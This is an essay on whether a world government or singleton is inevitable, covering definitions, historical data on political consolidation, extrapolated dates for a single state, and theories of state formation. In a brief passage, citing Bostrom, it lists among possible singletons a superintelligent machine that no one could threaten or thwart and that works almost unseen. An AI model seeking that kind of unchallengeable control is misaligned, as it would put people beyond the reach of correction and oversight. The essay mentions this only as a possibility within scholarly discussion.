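# Is a World Government or Singleton Inevitable? Historical Consolidation and the Timing of Selection

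## What is meant by a world government, a singleton and selection

World government is the idea of all humankind living under one political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought through Dante, who wanted a universal monarch to judge between quarrelling rulers, to Albert Einstein, who in 1946 called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. The idea has also long had critics. Thomas Hobbes thought that a world of many states caused individuals less misery than life without any state, so people had less reason to set up a government over governments. Immanuel Kant feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

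Much of that older debate was about whether a single authority would be good, which is a separate question from whether one will emerge anyway. Some writers think political units will keep merging until one authority governs everyone. Others think this depends on events, or that such a union could break up again. Fewer writers have considered timing. Even if a single authority does arrive, competition may by then have changed who is left to govern and what they want. How plausible these possibilities seem depends a great deal on how the terms are defined.

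### World government

Perhaps the most common definition of a state in the social sciences comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. He held that a state can be defined only by the means peculiar to it, physical force, and not by its aims. Others, such as security guards, may use force only as far as the state permits. "Legitimate" means that people regard the force as rightful, whether out of habit, devotion to a leader or respect for law. Weber's definition does not require that they be correct.

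In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi adapts this to the whole world by removing the limit of territory, and treats any place in outer space that humans or their successors control as part of the world. A world government, or world state, is then a single political authority with a monopoly on legitimate force over all humanity.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt (2003) uses nearly the same definition but gives more detail. He requires the people who control organised violence to act as a team, with none of them free to make war alone, and those who live under their power to accept it as legitimate. The state must also have the exclusive right to enforce the law, and its members must share enough of a common identity to act consistently as one agent. Wendt thinks the present world would need three large changes to meet these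 conditions. States would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about force.

Wendt's definition requires neither a single capital nor a single army. National armies could remain and do enforcement work for the common authority under an arrangement something like NATO, and members could keep control of their culture, economy and local politics. A "completed" European Union that covered the globe would qualify. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) outlined an even more limited body, perhaps a strengthened United Nations, with authority over organised killing and very little else. Separate countries might still run education, taxation and most of the daily business of government.

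Richard Falk, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, reserves the term "world government" for an order with complete disarmament of states and regions, compulsory settlement of disputes, a global legislature with powers of enforcement and some central leadership. Someone could dismiss world government in Falk's sense as hopeless and still expect one in Wendt's. A looser definition that didn't require a monopoly on force might already include the United Nations. Wendt rejects that option because it makes the claim of inevitability easier to defend and less interesting.

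Existing international bodies fall well short of Weber's test. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it cannot force a defiant state to comply. Writers usually call this global governance. Assadi holds that global organisations would become a world government if they gained the ability to enforce their own decisions directly. Some cases are hard to classify. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, and a worldwide confederation of that type would raise the same doubt.

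### Singleton

"Singleton" is a broader term than "world government". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took it from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

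A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, provided that nobody else was strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Such a machine might work almost unseen, guaranteeing security while people got on with their lives.

Bostrom counts some worlds without a ruler as singletons. In one example, a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. While the followers are few, outsiders lose little by ignoring them. Once there are enough of them, and they can detect and punish cheating, joining benefits even people who care nothing for the code, so it may spread to everyone. If the code is also demanding enough to steer the whole society towards common goals, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures happen to converge on the same fundamental values.

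These cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve, but they need not share anything else. A singleton can include a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

A government of the whole Earth might not be a singleton. If independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, they would be other agencies at the top level, able to compete with or threaten it. Bostrom's test is causal contact, so many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

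Bostrom treats world government in the ordinary sense as one kind of singleton, but Wendt's definition of a state does not fit this exactly. A machine or junta that ruled everyone by terror alone would be a singleton, but Wendt would not call it a state, because he requires that subjects accept the power over them as right. Wendt's most minimal world state also leaves taxation to its members, so it is doubtful that it would have the second of Bostrom's powers. "World authority" is a convenient general term for a world government or another kind of singleton.

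The singleton hypothesis is Bostrom's name for the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question and judges the hypothesis "more likely true than not". He offers three supports:

- Human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies, and extending the trend (which can be checked against the number and size of states) leads to a singleton.
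- New technology, such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence, could make central control easier or give one party a lead that it could stop everyone else from closing.
- If some grave problems of coordination need a singleton to solve them, support for creating one may grow as those problems become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe.

These are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but Bostrom does not present them as proof. He notes that widespread cryptography could work against a singleton that depends on strong central control, and that resistance might prevent a singleton if the drawbacks of creating it outweigh the benefits. The reasons also suggest rather different kinds of singleton. If demand for coordination grows, many powers might build one together, whereas a party with a technological lead might impose its will on the rest.

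### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call a world authority inevitable may have any of four claims in mind:

- One authority will form at some time.
- It will form by a given date.
- It will last.
- It will form early enough to control selection, the process by which some traits spread at the expense of others.

Wendt defends the claim that a single authority will form at some time, and Bostrom thinks it probable. The claim is compatible with a wait of ten thousand years. In 2003 Wendt guessed that a single authority would take 100 to 200 years to form, but he put a question mark after the figure and said his argument did not depend on it. Twelve years later he repeated both the figure and the caveat. So even a successful argument of this kind is no evidence for any particular date.

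The claim that a single authority will form is also separate from the claim that it will last. Bostrom says only that a singleton might be perpetually stable, if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years, break up into competing successors, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life.

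Forming early enough to control selection is the most demanding of the four. Whether it happens depends on how fast political units merge and how fast competition changes the population in the meantime, so the record of mergers alone cannot settle the question. The authority would also have to last and have the right powers. Wendt's most minimal world state would end selection by war, but it might leave economic and cultural competition much as before because it would have no power over either.

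### Selection and the evolutionary future

Selection is change in a population that happens when some inherited or copied traits spread faster than others. It requires differences between members, a way of passing those differences on, and a connection between the differences and how widely they spread. It can happen without anyone planning or noticing the outcome.

The most familiar kind of selection is genetic. Zebras whose stripes hid them better on the savannah survived more often and left more offspring, until stripes were universal. The same logic applies to institutions. Wendt mentions the suggestion that states with a monopoly of force had a competitive advantage over groups without one, which would help to explain why the territorial state is now the standard form. He also cites Kenneth Waltz's theory of the balance of power, in which states that fail to balance against their rivals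 disappear. The theory does not require any government to understand this process.

The best example of selection among cultures is the spread of farming, which Assadi attributes to competition between communities. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, and nearly everyone ended up a farmer. Yet early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity and nobody at the time could have coordinated a different choice.

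Software that people can copy would also be subject to selection. In an example he acknowledges is speculative, Assadi considers digital minds, hypothetical software that might one day do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. These minds could be easy to duplicate and modify. Under uncontrolled competition, the versions that did their jobs best would multiply, and those might be the ones with more focus, more joy in work, or more fear of underperforming. Assadi expects that such minds could evolve rapidly because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child.

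A lineage is a line of descent or copying that passes on its traits, such as a family, a culture, an institution, or the successive copies of one digital mind. One kind of lineage can survive while another ends, as when a hunter-gatherer family took up farming and kept its line of descent but lost its way of life. The question of who will be left when a world authority forms may therefore have different answers for genes, customs, institutions and values.

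Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition between actors drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi compares that direction with what the dominant actors would have done before the competition began if they had been able to set the world's course deliberately. Businesses competing under rules adopted for a purpose are not a sign of an evolutionary future, and neither is a compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied. Assadi treats human extinction as a separate matter.

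Under this definition, such a future could be good or bad. "Humanity choosing its future" in this sense is also less democratic than it sounds. Because the definition compares outcomes with the wishes of dominant actors, a future that a small group of leaders picked for everyone could count as chosen.

Assadi describes two ways competition could have this effect. It might settle into a stable pattern that lasts indefinitely, which becomes more likely if technology stops changing what is advantageous. Or it might change what the actors themselves value. The second possibility makes timing matter. If competition has already altered people's values, a world government that later halts it and makes a deliberate choice will choose with the altered values.

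Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or strong defensive advantage. None of them guarantees prevention. He finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid such a future if all three were absent, and he uses this to derive a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but have long-run effects that people do not want. Multilateral coordination, meaning binding cooperation among independent powers without a government above them, could do the same by agreement. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which in the 1970s limited licences, assigned fishing spots by lot, rotated the boats through them and policed the system itself. His global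 example is the successful campaign to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If such coordination became complete and self-enforcing, it would look much like the singleton without a ruler in Bostrom's example of the moral code, so there is no sharp boundary between multilateral coordination and a singleton.

Defensive advantage, by contrast, requires no common authority or agreement. It exists when holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, and a community with enough of it can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Assadi suggests the Andaman Islanders as a possible precedent. Before farming peoples had ships that could reach the islands, the sea protected a way of life that farmers had gradually displaced from arable land on the major continents.

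## The historical record: have states become fewer and larger?

Several scholars have measured the trend towards larger political units that Bostrom cited in support of the singleton hypothesis. They agree that consolidation, the merging of independent political units into fewer and larger ones, has prevailed for at least the last three thousand years. They agree much less about how fast it has happened and when, if ever, it would leave a single state.

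### Counting political units

The simplest measure is the number of independent political units, from villages to empires. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro put the peak at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193.

The number of political units rose for a long time before it fell. The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, cites Carneiro's earlier estimates, from 1978, of fewer than 200,000 units around 9000 BC and a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. The rise came from population growth. When a village grew too big, it split, and the people who left founded another. Chiefdoms, in which one chief controls several villages, appeared in Mesopotamia around 5000 BC, but for more than three thousand years larger units absorbed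 villages more slowly than new villages formed. Absorption then became faster than formation, which Carneiro attributes mainly to conquest.

These are rough estimates, and the two peaks differ by 500 years and 100,000 units. *More People and Yet Fewer States*, the opening chapter of a 2024 book by Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, starts from a much lower figure. It describes a fall from tens of thousands of tribes and states to a few hundred over 5,000 years, while the world's population grew from 10 million to 8 billion. The estimates probably differ largely because it is hard to say when a hamlet or a band of hunters counts as a separate political unit. All of them show a steep decline, since even a fall from 30,000 units to 200 is a reduction of more than 99 per cent.

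Another drawback of a plain count is that it weights Nauru the same as China. If ten island states formed a federation, the count would drop by nine, even though the change would affect hardly anyone.

### The effective number of states

Taagepera deals with this by using the "effective number", a measure that political scientists developed for parties in parliaments. Take each state's share of the world's land (or people), square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

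N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Suppose the world had four states, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The squares of the shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. One divided by 0.30 gives an effective number of 3.3, meaning this world is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal states. If the smallest state broke into ten equal pieces, the plain count would rise from 4 to 13, but the effective number would rise only from 3.3 to 3.4. If the largest state split in half instead, the plain count would rise from 4 to 5 and the effective number from 3.3 to 4.5.

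Because large states dominate the result, a historian can calculate it fairly well without knowing much about the small ones. The drawback is that quite different worlds can have the same score. Taagepera points out that shares of 34, 33 and 33 per cent give an effective number of 3.0, and so do shares of 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 per cent. In the second world one state already has more than half of the total, which matters a good deal to anyone asking whether a single authority is near.

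Taagepera measured areas from historical atlases and counted each single-coloured patch as one state. He assumed that unmarked land belonged to many small units. His total area is 133 million square kilometres, which is all dry land outside Antarctica.

Before the first states formed in Egypt and Mesopotamia, the effective number of polities by area may have been around one million. Taagepera calls this an extremely rough estimate and gives 100,000 as a possible lower limit. Between about 3000 and 600 BC, the number slowly fell to 10,000 in periods of empire-building, and at times rose back above 100,000 when empires broke up.

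The effective number of states then fell suddenly, to around 600, between 650 and 500 BC, as Achaemenid Persia grew to 5.5 million square kilometres. Persia grew so large partly because it sent messages by relay stations and gave provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes. Over the next two thousand years the effective number fell to 30 under the Mongols, whose empire covered 24 million square kilometres, but it kept returning to nearly 1,000 when large empires collapsed. In the late 1100s the world's largest state, that of the Jurchen in northern China, ruled less than half the area that Persia had seventeen centuries earlier.

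Since 1800 the effective number of states by area has stayed below 30. It reached its lowest value, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire covered 35 million square kilometres, or 26 per cent of the land. By 1990 it had risen to 19, and the breakup of the Soviet Union raised it to 24.

In Taagepera's reading, the modern period is distinctive because many large, fairly stable states exist at the same time. Six of the fifteen largest states in history still existed when he wrote: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. Russia, the largest of the six, had about 13 per cent of the land, a smaller share than the Mongols or the British once held. So today's low number comes from several large states existing side by side, none of them close to taking over the rest.

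The figures for population look different. The effective number by population fell from about a thousand to about 5 around AD 100, at the time of the Roman and Han empires. It was about 5 again after 1800 and rose to 15 by 1995. Taagepera describes it as essentially stationary since AD 100. Much of the rise after 1800 is due to China, whose share of the world's people fell from 37 per cent in 1800 to 21 per cent in 1995 because populations elsewhere grew faster. The measure can therefore change a lot without any state merging or splitting.

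Large states have not become longer-lived either. Taagepera measured how long each of 78 major states stayed above half its maximum stable size before it declined for good. The median was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia, and only 16 states lasted 300 years or more. States that expanded slowly tended to last somewhat longer, but the correlation was weak. Consolidation has mostly happened when one empire fell and a later one, often somewhere else, grew larger.

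### Upward sweeps

Sociologists who study systems of interacting states have tried to describe this stop-start pattern more exactly. In *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues define a normal cycle as one in which the largest state in a region rises to about the usual peak and declines, and then it or another state rises again. If the size of the largest state doubles or more, they call the change an "upward sweep" when the new scale becomes normal and a "surge" when the size later drops back to the old norm. They use "collapse" only for declines that go well below the usual low point.

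They applied this scheme to Taagepera's area figures for what they call the Central System, the network of states that began in Mesopotamia and Egypt and eventually included the whole world. They found five upward sweeps: Akkadian and Egyptian, West Asian and Mediterranean, Islamic, Mongol, and modern. Long plateaus separated these sweeps. The Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia covered about 0.8 million square kilometres, and Egypt did not match it until a thousand years after its fall. At their height, Rome and Parthia were no larger than the Persian and Hellenistic empires of several centuries earlier.

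The Mongol case fits the definition badly and looks more like a surge. In Taagepera's data the empire fell apart soon after 1309, and around 1400 no state was larger than 4.4 million square kilometres, less than Achaemenid Persia had ruled nineteen centuries earlier. If the Mongol case was a surge, the series has four lasting steps, though the latest is too recent for anyone to be sure it will last.

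In *Uneven Political Development*, Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2015) extended the work to ten world regions. They report that individual empires often fell but whole systems rarely collapsed, because another large state usually rose soon afterwards. They also report that 13 of 22 upward sweeps in the size of empires probably came from states outside the established centre of their region. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that extend the growth of whichever state is largest at the time.

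The same paper objects to treating the globe as one system over thousands of years, as Taagepera does. He was aware that the Americas and Australia had almost no contact with Eurasia for most of the period, and that light cavalry took 400 years to spread from the Middle East to China. He argues that the data would not fit a simple curve so well if the assumption were badly wrong. But a good fit shows only that the worldwide total fell fairly steadily, not that the Incas and the Ottomans were ever competing for the same place. Most of the 5,000-year decline came from unification inside regions that were barely connected, and competition among all the world's states began only a few centuries ago.

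### Published dates for a single state

Taagepera proposed that the effective number falls by a constant percentage each year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. His best fits, where t is the year AD, were:

N (area) = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t)

N (population) = 31 × e^(−0.0008t)

According to these equations, the area number halves about every 365 years and the population number about every 870 years. The area equation fits better, explaining 90 per cent of the variation, compared with 68 per cent for the population equation.

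Taagepera also expected the two numbers to be related. States tend to form where people are, so population should be more concentrated than land, and the population number should lie between 1 and the area number. Having no other information, he took the geometric mean of those limits, which is the square root of the area number. The fitted lines roughly follow this rule. Under it, they should meet at 1, where one state has all the land and people, but they meet at about 2.

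The area line reaches 1 around the year 3800 and the population line around 4300. When Taagepera made the lines obey the square-root rule exactly, both reached 1 in 3982. He takes such a date to be when a single state has an even chance of existing. The actual area values lie within a factor of ten of the line, and the lower edge of that band reaches 1 around 2600, so he considers even a brief world state before then highly unlikely.

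Taagepera returned to the question with Nemčok in *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024), which follows only the leading state of each period. The trend in that state's area points to a single world state around the year 4400, and the trend in its share of population points to one around 5300. Another chapter of their book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, updates the effective number of states, which gives a date of 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Combining all four measures gives 4600.

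Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, coded all 289 cases in a worldwide catalogue of archaeological traditions for political integration, roughly the degree to which local communities belong to larger political units. They found that integration had risen along a quadratic curve for 12,000 years, and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000. A forum essay, *One World Government by 2150*, tracks the number of voters in the largest election ever held. That record has doubled about every 30 years for five centuries, reaching 642 million in 2024, and at that rate it would equal the world's population around 2150.

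| Forecast | What it extends | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| *One World Government by 2150* | Voters in the largest election | About 2150 |
| Naroll (1967), as Taagepera reports | Past empires | Even chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro (1978), as Taagepera reports | Number of political units | About 2300 |
| Marano (1973), as Taagepera reports | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by area | About 3800 |
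| Taagepera | Effective number by population | About 4300 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective number by area | About 3700 |
| *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* | Effective number by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Area of the largest state | About 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Population share of the most populous state | About 5300 |
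| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration in the archaeological record | By 5000 |

Some of these dates are tentative. Carneiro still called the trend irresistible in a 2005 interview, but by then he said a world state, "if it happens", would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands. Taagepera and Nemčok insist that projections are not predictions, though they think a single state is highly unlikely much before the year 3000. Wendt's guess of 100 to 200 years is far sooner than most of these dates and does not come from a data series.

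### How much the dates depend on choices

The choice of measure matters greatly. The 2024 book uses the same history to derive dates 1,600 years apart, depending on whether it measures land or population, and whether it measures the leading state or all states.

Some measures also pick up changes that have nothing to do with states merging. The size of the largest election grows when a country gives more people the vote or its population grows. India could set a new record at every election for decades without gaining any territory. The essay's date illustrates how easily a straight line on a logarithmic chart can suggest a political event.

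Area has a similar weakness, which Taagepera himself points out. Empires often set new records by claiming land where hardly anyone lived, such as steppe, desert and tundra. Apart from Antarctica, no such land is left to claim. A state setting a new record now would have to take land from other states or unite with them, so past growth in area probably overstates how easily a state could grow today.

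The choice of years matters at least as much. Taking two points from a series and assuming a constant percentage change between them is a cruder method than Taagepera's fits, but it shows how sensitive the result is:

| Measure | From | To | Date at which the line reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of political units | 200,000 in 9000 BC | 193 in 2005 | About 10,300 |
| Number of political units | 600,000 in 1000 BC | 193 in 2005 | About 4000 |
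| Effective number by area | 1,000 in about 1190 | 24 in 1995 | About 2700 |
| Effective number by area | 30 in 1309 | 24 in 1995 | About 11,800 |
| Effective number by area | 9 in 1925 | 24 in 1995 | Never |
| Effective number by population | 5 in AD 100 | 15 in 1995 | Never |

Extrapolating from the fragmented world of 1190 gives a single state in about seven centuries, but starting at the height of the Mongol Empire, little more than a hundred years later, gives a wait of nearly ten thousand years. Carneiro's counts also don't easily support his own early date of 2300. If his count fell from its peak at a constant rate, it would reach one in about the year 4000, so the earlier date requires the decline to speed up a lot.

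The best argument for Taagepera's approach is that a longer series gives steadier results, but the end point matters even over five millennia. A line from one million around 3200 BC to the value for 1995 reaches one state around 3550, while a line ending at the value for 1925 reaches it around 2900. The difference of more than six centuries comes from decolonisation and the Soviet collapse in the seventy years between those end points.

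The result also depends on the shape of the curve chosen. A curve that falls by a constant percentage must eventually reach 1, so fitting one always produces a date. In earlier work, Taagepera had fitted the size of the largest state with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that flattens out as it approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. The ceiling in this case was all the land on Earth. On that basis, he expected no stable empire of almost worldwide size for at least a thousand years.

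### One history, and a recent reversal

The many dates in the thousands all come from the same history, and several rest on the same measurements of area, so they do not independently confirm one another. Five thousand years also do not amount to thousands of separate observations, because a large empire can dominate the figures for a century or more. Taagepera and Nemčok name five successive record-holders: Old Egypt, Achaemenid Persia, the Caliphate, the Mongols and Britain. When a curve rests on about five big steps, an r² of 0.90 is much weaker evidence than it would normally be.

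If states grew in steps, a smooth line may be the wrong model. Widdowson, in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, suggests that several villages fuse into a chiefdom, several chiefdoms into a simple state, and several simple states into a complex one, so that sizes increase by roughly equal multiples. On this view, the date of the next step depends on when the conditions for it arrive, and the average speed of earlier steps is little help in predicting it. Taagepera and Nemčok link the three phases in the size of the largest state to faster messages. But a message can now reach any government on Earth in about a second, so further gains in speed can contribute little more.

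The last two centuries fit the long trend poorly. By a count that economists have used to study trade and borders, the world had 125 countries in 1820 and 54 just before the First World War. The number has since more than tripled, to over 190, whereas someone who projected the earlier decline in 1913 would have expected a single country by about 2350. As Widdowson notes, many modern countries celebrate an independence day, a sign that states arise by splitting as well as by merging.

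Whether this reversal is a departure from the long-run trend again depends on the measure. By area, the world of 1995 was close to the trend. Taagepera's equation gives an effective number of 29 for that year, and the real figure was 24. The Britain-dominated world of 1925 was much further from it, since the equation gives 34 and the real figure was 9. Decolonisation can therefore be seen as a return to the trend after an unusual period of empire. By population, though, the equation gives 6 for 1995 and the real figure was 15, so the world was much more divided than the trend implies.

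Naroll's forecast shows the risk of assuming that current conditions will persist. In 1967 he assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, and he saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to break up. It broke up 24 years later, leaving Russia as the largest state, with about three quarters of the Soviet Union's area.

Chase-Dunn and colleagues still think the general trend is towards larger units, and that decolonisation has partly masked it. They cite the growing size of successive leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the United States, and the spread of international organisations. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, a paper from the same research institute, adds that the leading power has also grown relative to the whole system. But it observes that the modern system has been exceptionally resistant to one state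 conquering all the other leading states, which happened repeatedly in earlier systems. A leading power does not govern the other states, so by Weber's test the growth of American influence does not bring the number of states closer to one.

*Is Political Evolution Over?* (Graber 2015) raises a related puzzle about the twentieth century. In Graber's view, population pressure and war had driven earlier mergers, and the century had plenty of both, yet the average population of nations rose only modestly. He suggests that pressure and war may be necessary for mergers but not sufficient, or that consolidation continued in a new form, as states gave up a little autonomy to join the League of Nations and then the United Nations. For the second explanation, he reports a strong statistical relationship between voluntary federation and population density, using eleven observations taken ten years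 apart. This evidence is thin, because population density rose throughout the century and so will correlate with almost anything else that grew over the same period. Members of the United Nations also kept their own armies and the right to decide when to use them.

### The opposite reading

No state has ever ruled the whole world. In five thousand years, none has held much more than a quarter of the land, and by the estimates Taagepera uses, even China at its peak had only 37 per cent of the world's people. Every large empire that has ended either broke up or was taken over by a successor.

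Someone who stresses the trend can answer that a lack of precedent does not rule out a larger state, since every record size was once unprecedented. In 700 BC no state had ever covered more than 1.1 million square kilometres, and two hundred years later Persia covered five times that. The long record establishes that limits on size can give way after holding for a thousand years or more, and that mergers have far outweighed splits over several millennia. It gives no reason to expect a single state within the next few centuries, and it contains no example of the last step, from a few large states to one.

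The absence of a world state so far is only mild evidence against one forming in the future. For most of the past five thousand years, no government could have run the Earth, because its orders would have had to travel by horse and sailing ship. If a world state has been feasible only since long-distance telegraph lines, one has had about 160 years to form. Even if the chance had been 0.5 per cent in each of those years, there would have been a 45 per cent chance of seeing none so far. The same yearly chance, if it continued, would make a world state more than 90 per cent likely within the next 500 years. A yearly chance a hundred times smaller would make the absence of a world state so far only about twice as likely.

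## Why states merge, why they split, and why the last merger may differ

Whether the number of states will keep falling depends on what made it fall in the past. If the main cause was war between neighbours, for example, that cause might no longer apply once only one state was left. Anthropologists have mainly asked why small societies merged into larger ones, while economists have focused more on why states do not grow without limit.

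### War with no escape

*The Circumscription Theory* (Carneiro, 2012) divides explanations of the first states into voluntary and coercive ones. Voluntary theories hold that villages gave up their independence because they expected to gain from it. One such theory, from the historian Karl Wittfogel, is that farmers in dry regions joined together to run larger irrigation works. Carneiro rejects all voluntary theories because, in his view, no political unit from a hamlet to an empire has ever willingly surrendered its sovereignty. The nearest thing to an exception is surrender under threat. The Incas had a policy of trying persuasion first, and small neighbours usually gave in when the Inca army was on their border.

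His own theory takes its name from circumscription, the enclosure of good farmland by barriers such as mountains, desert or sea. It has four steps:

1. Farming villages are independent and already fight one another over murders, accusations of witchcraft and stolen wives.
2. The population grows until good land is scarce, and villages begin to fight for land as well.
3. On open land the losers can move away, so villages stay separate. On enclosed land they have nowhere to go, and in the end they come under the winners' rule.
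4. The resulting chiefdom is larger than any village near it and tends to win further wars, so other villages must combine or lose. Chiefdoms then merge into larger chiefdoms and, in some places, into states.

Carneiro says the world's first states all arose on enclosed land. He also thinks the degree of enclosure mattered. Egypt's farmland was a narrow strip with desert on both sides, while Mesopotamia's was broader and had less definite edges. Chiefdoms seem to have appeared earlier in Mesopotamia, but Egypt united first and stayed united longer.

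By 2012 Carneiro had revised the theory. The Olmec and the Maya had formed complex chiefdoms, if not states, without tight natural barriers, so he concluded that enclosure speeds up state formation but is not essential to it. Rich fishing grounds or river soils could draw people together and give them something to fight over. Crowded neighbours could also block a defeated village's escape, though less completely than a desert would, which might explain why states came later to western Europe and the Congo.

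Carneiro also changed his mind about how the first chiefs got their power. He originally thought that one village conquered others in turn. He later thought it more likely that several villages chose a temporary war leader and fought so often that he was nearly always in command, until he and his loyal warriors refused to step down. In this version, the villages join the alliance by choice but later lose the ability to leave.

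Carneiro reports that he has found no chiefdom or state that formed without war playing a significant part at some stage. But he also thinks that nearly all independent villages fought wars. If so, war alone cannot explain why some villages merged and others stayed apart for thousands of years. Enclosure has to explain the difference, and the more substitutes for enclosure the theory allows, the harder it is to find a case that would count against the theory.

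One could apply the theory to the whole Earth, which is also enclosed, since a defeated state today has no empty land to move to. But most modern states can import food and don't need a neighbour's fields, so the pressure that started the process is much weaker than it was in the Nile Valley.

*Political Integration without Warfare* (2012), a reply to Carneiro, accepts that larger governments usually formed through conquest or the threat of it, but denies that they always did. Its main example is the Iroquois League, a voluntary confederation that united five peoples of what is now New York State for centuries. The paper suggests that peaceful union is easier when communities have common ancestors within the last thousand years, share a language and beliefs, intermarry, trade and have plenty of resources.

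The reply also cites a sample of 105 societies that outside powers had not yet pacified. Independent communities fought external wars at 52 per cent of the maximum frequency on the scale. The figure was 61 per cent for societies with one level of government above the community, and 71 per cent for those with two or more. So war among independent villages was not constant, contrary to Carneiro's assumption. But societies with more levels of government fought more often, which is roughly what his theory predicts, although governments might also become more warlike after they grow.

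The Iroquois League is evidence that independent peoples sometimes unite by choice, but it is a poor model for a world state. Its members kept much of their independence, and the League kept the peace among them while they fought outsiders. The world's states have trade and easy communication, but no common language or religion.

### War as a form of selection

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has developed a theory that also centres on war but focuses on how large societies hold together. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) point out that large societies need customs and institutions that are a burden to maintain, such as trust in strangers, professional administration and schools that train officials. Within a society, people who benefit from these institutions without helping to maintain them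 do better than those who help, so the institutions tend to decay. But a society that keeps them can organise more people and will tend to defeat one that has lost them. The institutions spread if competition between societies is strong enough to outweigh the decay within each one.

The same theory explains why societies could grow beyond a few hundred people. By one well-known estimate, a person can keep track of only about 150 relationships, so the members of a larger group cannot all know one another. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, argue that humans got past this limit with symbols of membership, such as dialect, dress and religion, and with hierarchy, in which each leader needs to deal only with a superior and a handful of subordinates. In six historical empires, leaders had eight subordinates on average, and the number of levels rose by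 about one for each tenfold increase in population.

This makes administration look like a fairly minor obstacle to a world state. Early modern France governed 10 to 20 million people through five administrative levels, from the parish to the kingdom. At the same rate, a government of 8 billion people would need only about three more.

If war selects for large societies, the largest should appear where war was most intense. Nobody has good records of the intensity of war throughout history, so Turchin used cultural distance as a substitute, because wars between culturally distant peoples tend to be more destructive. He judged the frontier between settled farmers and mounted nomads to be the most dangerous. He listed 65 empires that covered more than a million square kilometres at their peak before 1800. Over 90 per cent lay in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi.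 China was unified fourteen times, in whole or in part, and only the Ming unification began in the south, away from the steppe.

The pattern is striking, but nearness to the steppe could matter for other reasons. Open country is easy to cross, for example, and so might simply be easier to conquer. Turchin and colleagues tested the idea in more detail with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia. They divided the map into squares 100 kilometres on a side and made each of the 2,647 farming squares an independent society at the start. The simulation then ran as follows:

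- Each society had a list of cooperative institutions, which it could gain but was much more likely to lose.
- Societies attacked their neighbours, and those with more territory and more institutions were more likely to win.
- A defeated square sometimes took on the winner's institutions. This happened more often where military technology was more advanced.
- Military technology began next to the steppe and gradually spread outwards, as chariots and cavalry did.
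- Mountains made a square easier to defend.

The researchers compared the simulation's results with historical maps of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The simulation explained 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states existed. When they removed the effect of spreading military technology, the figure fell to 16 per cent. The simulation also fit poorly when the technology started in random places, so the shape of the continents alone does not explain the match.

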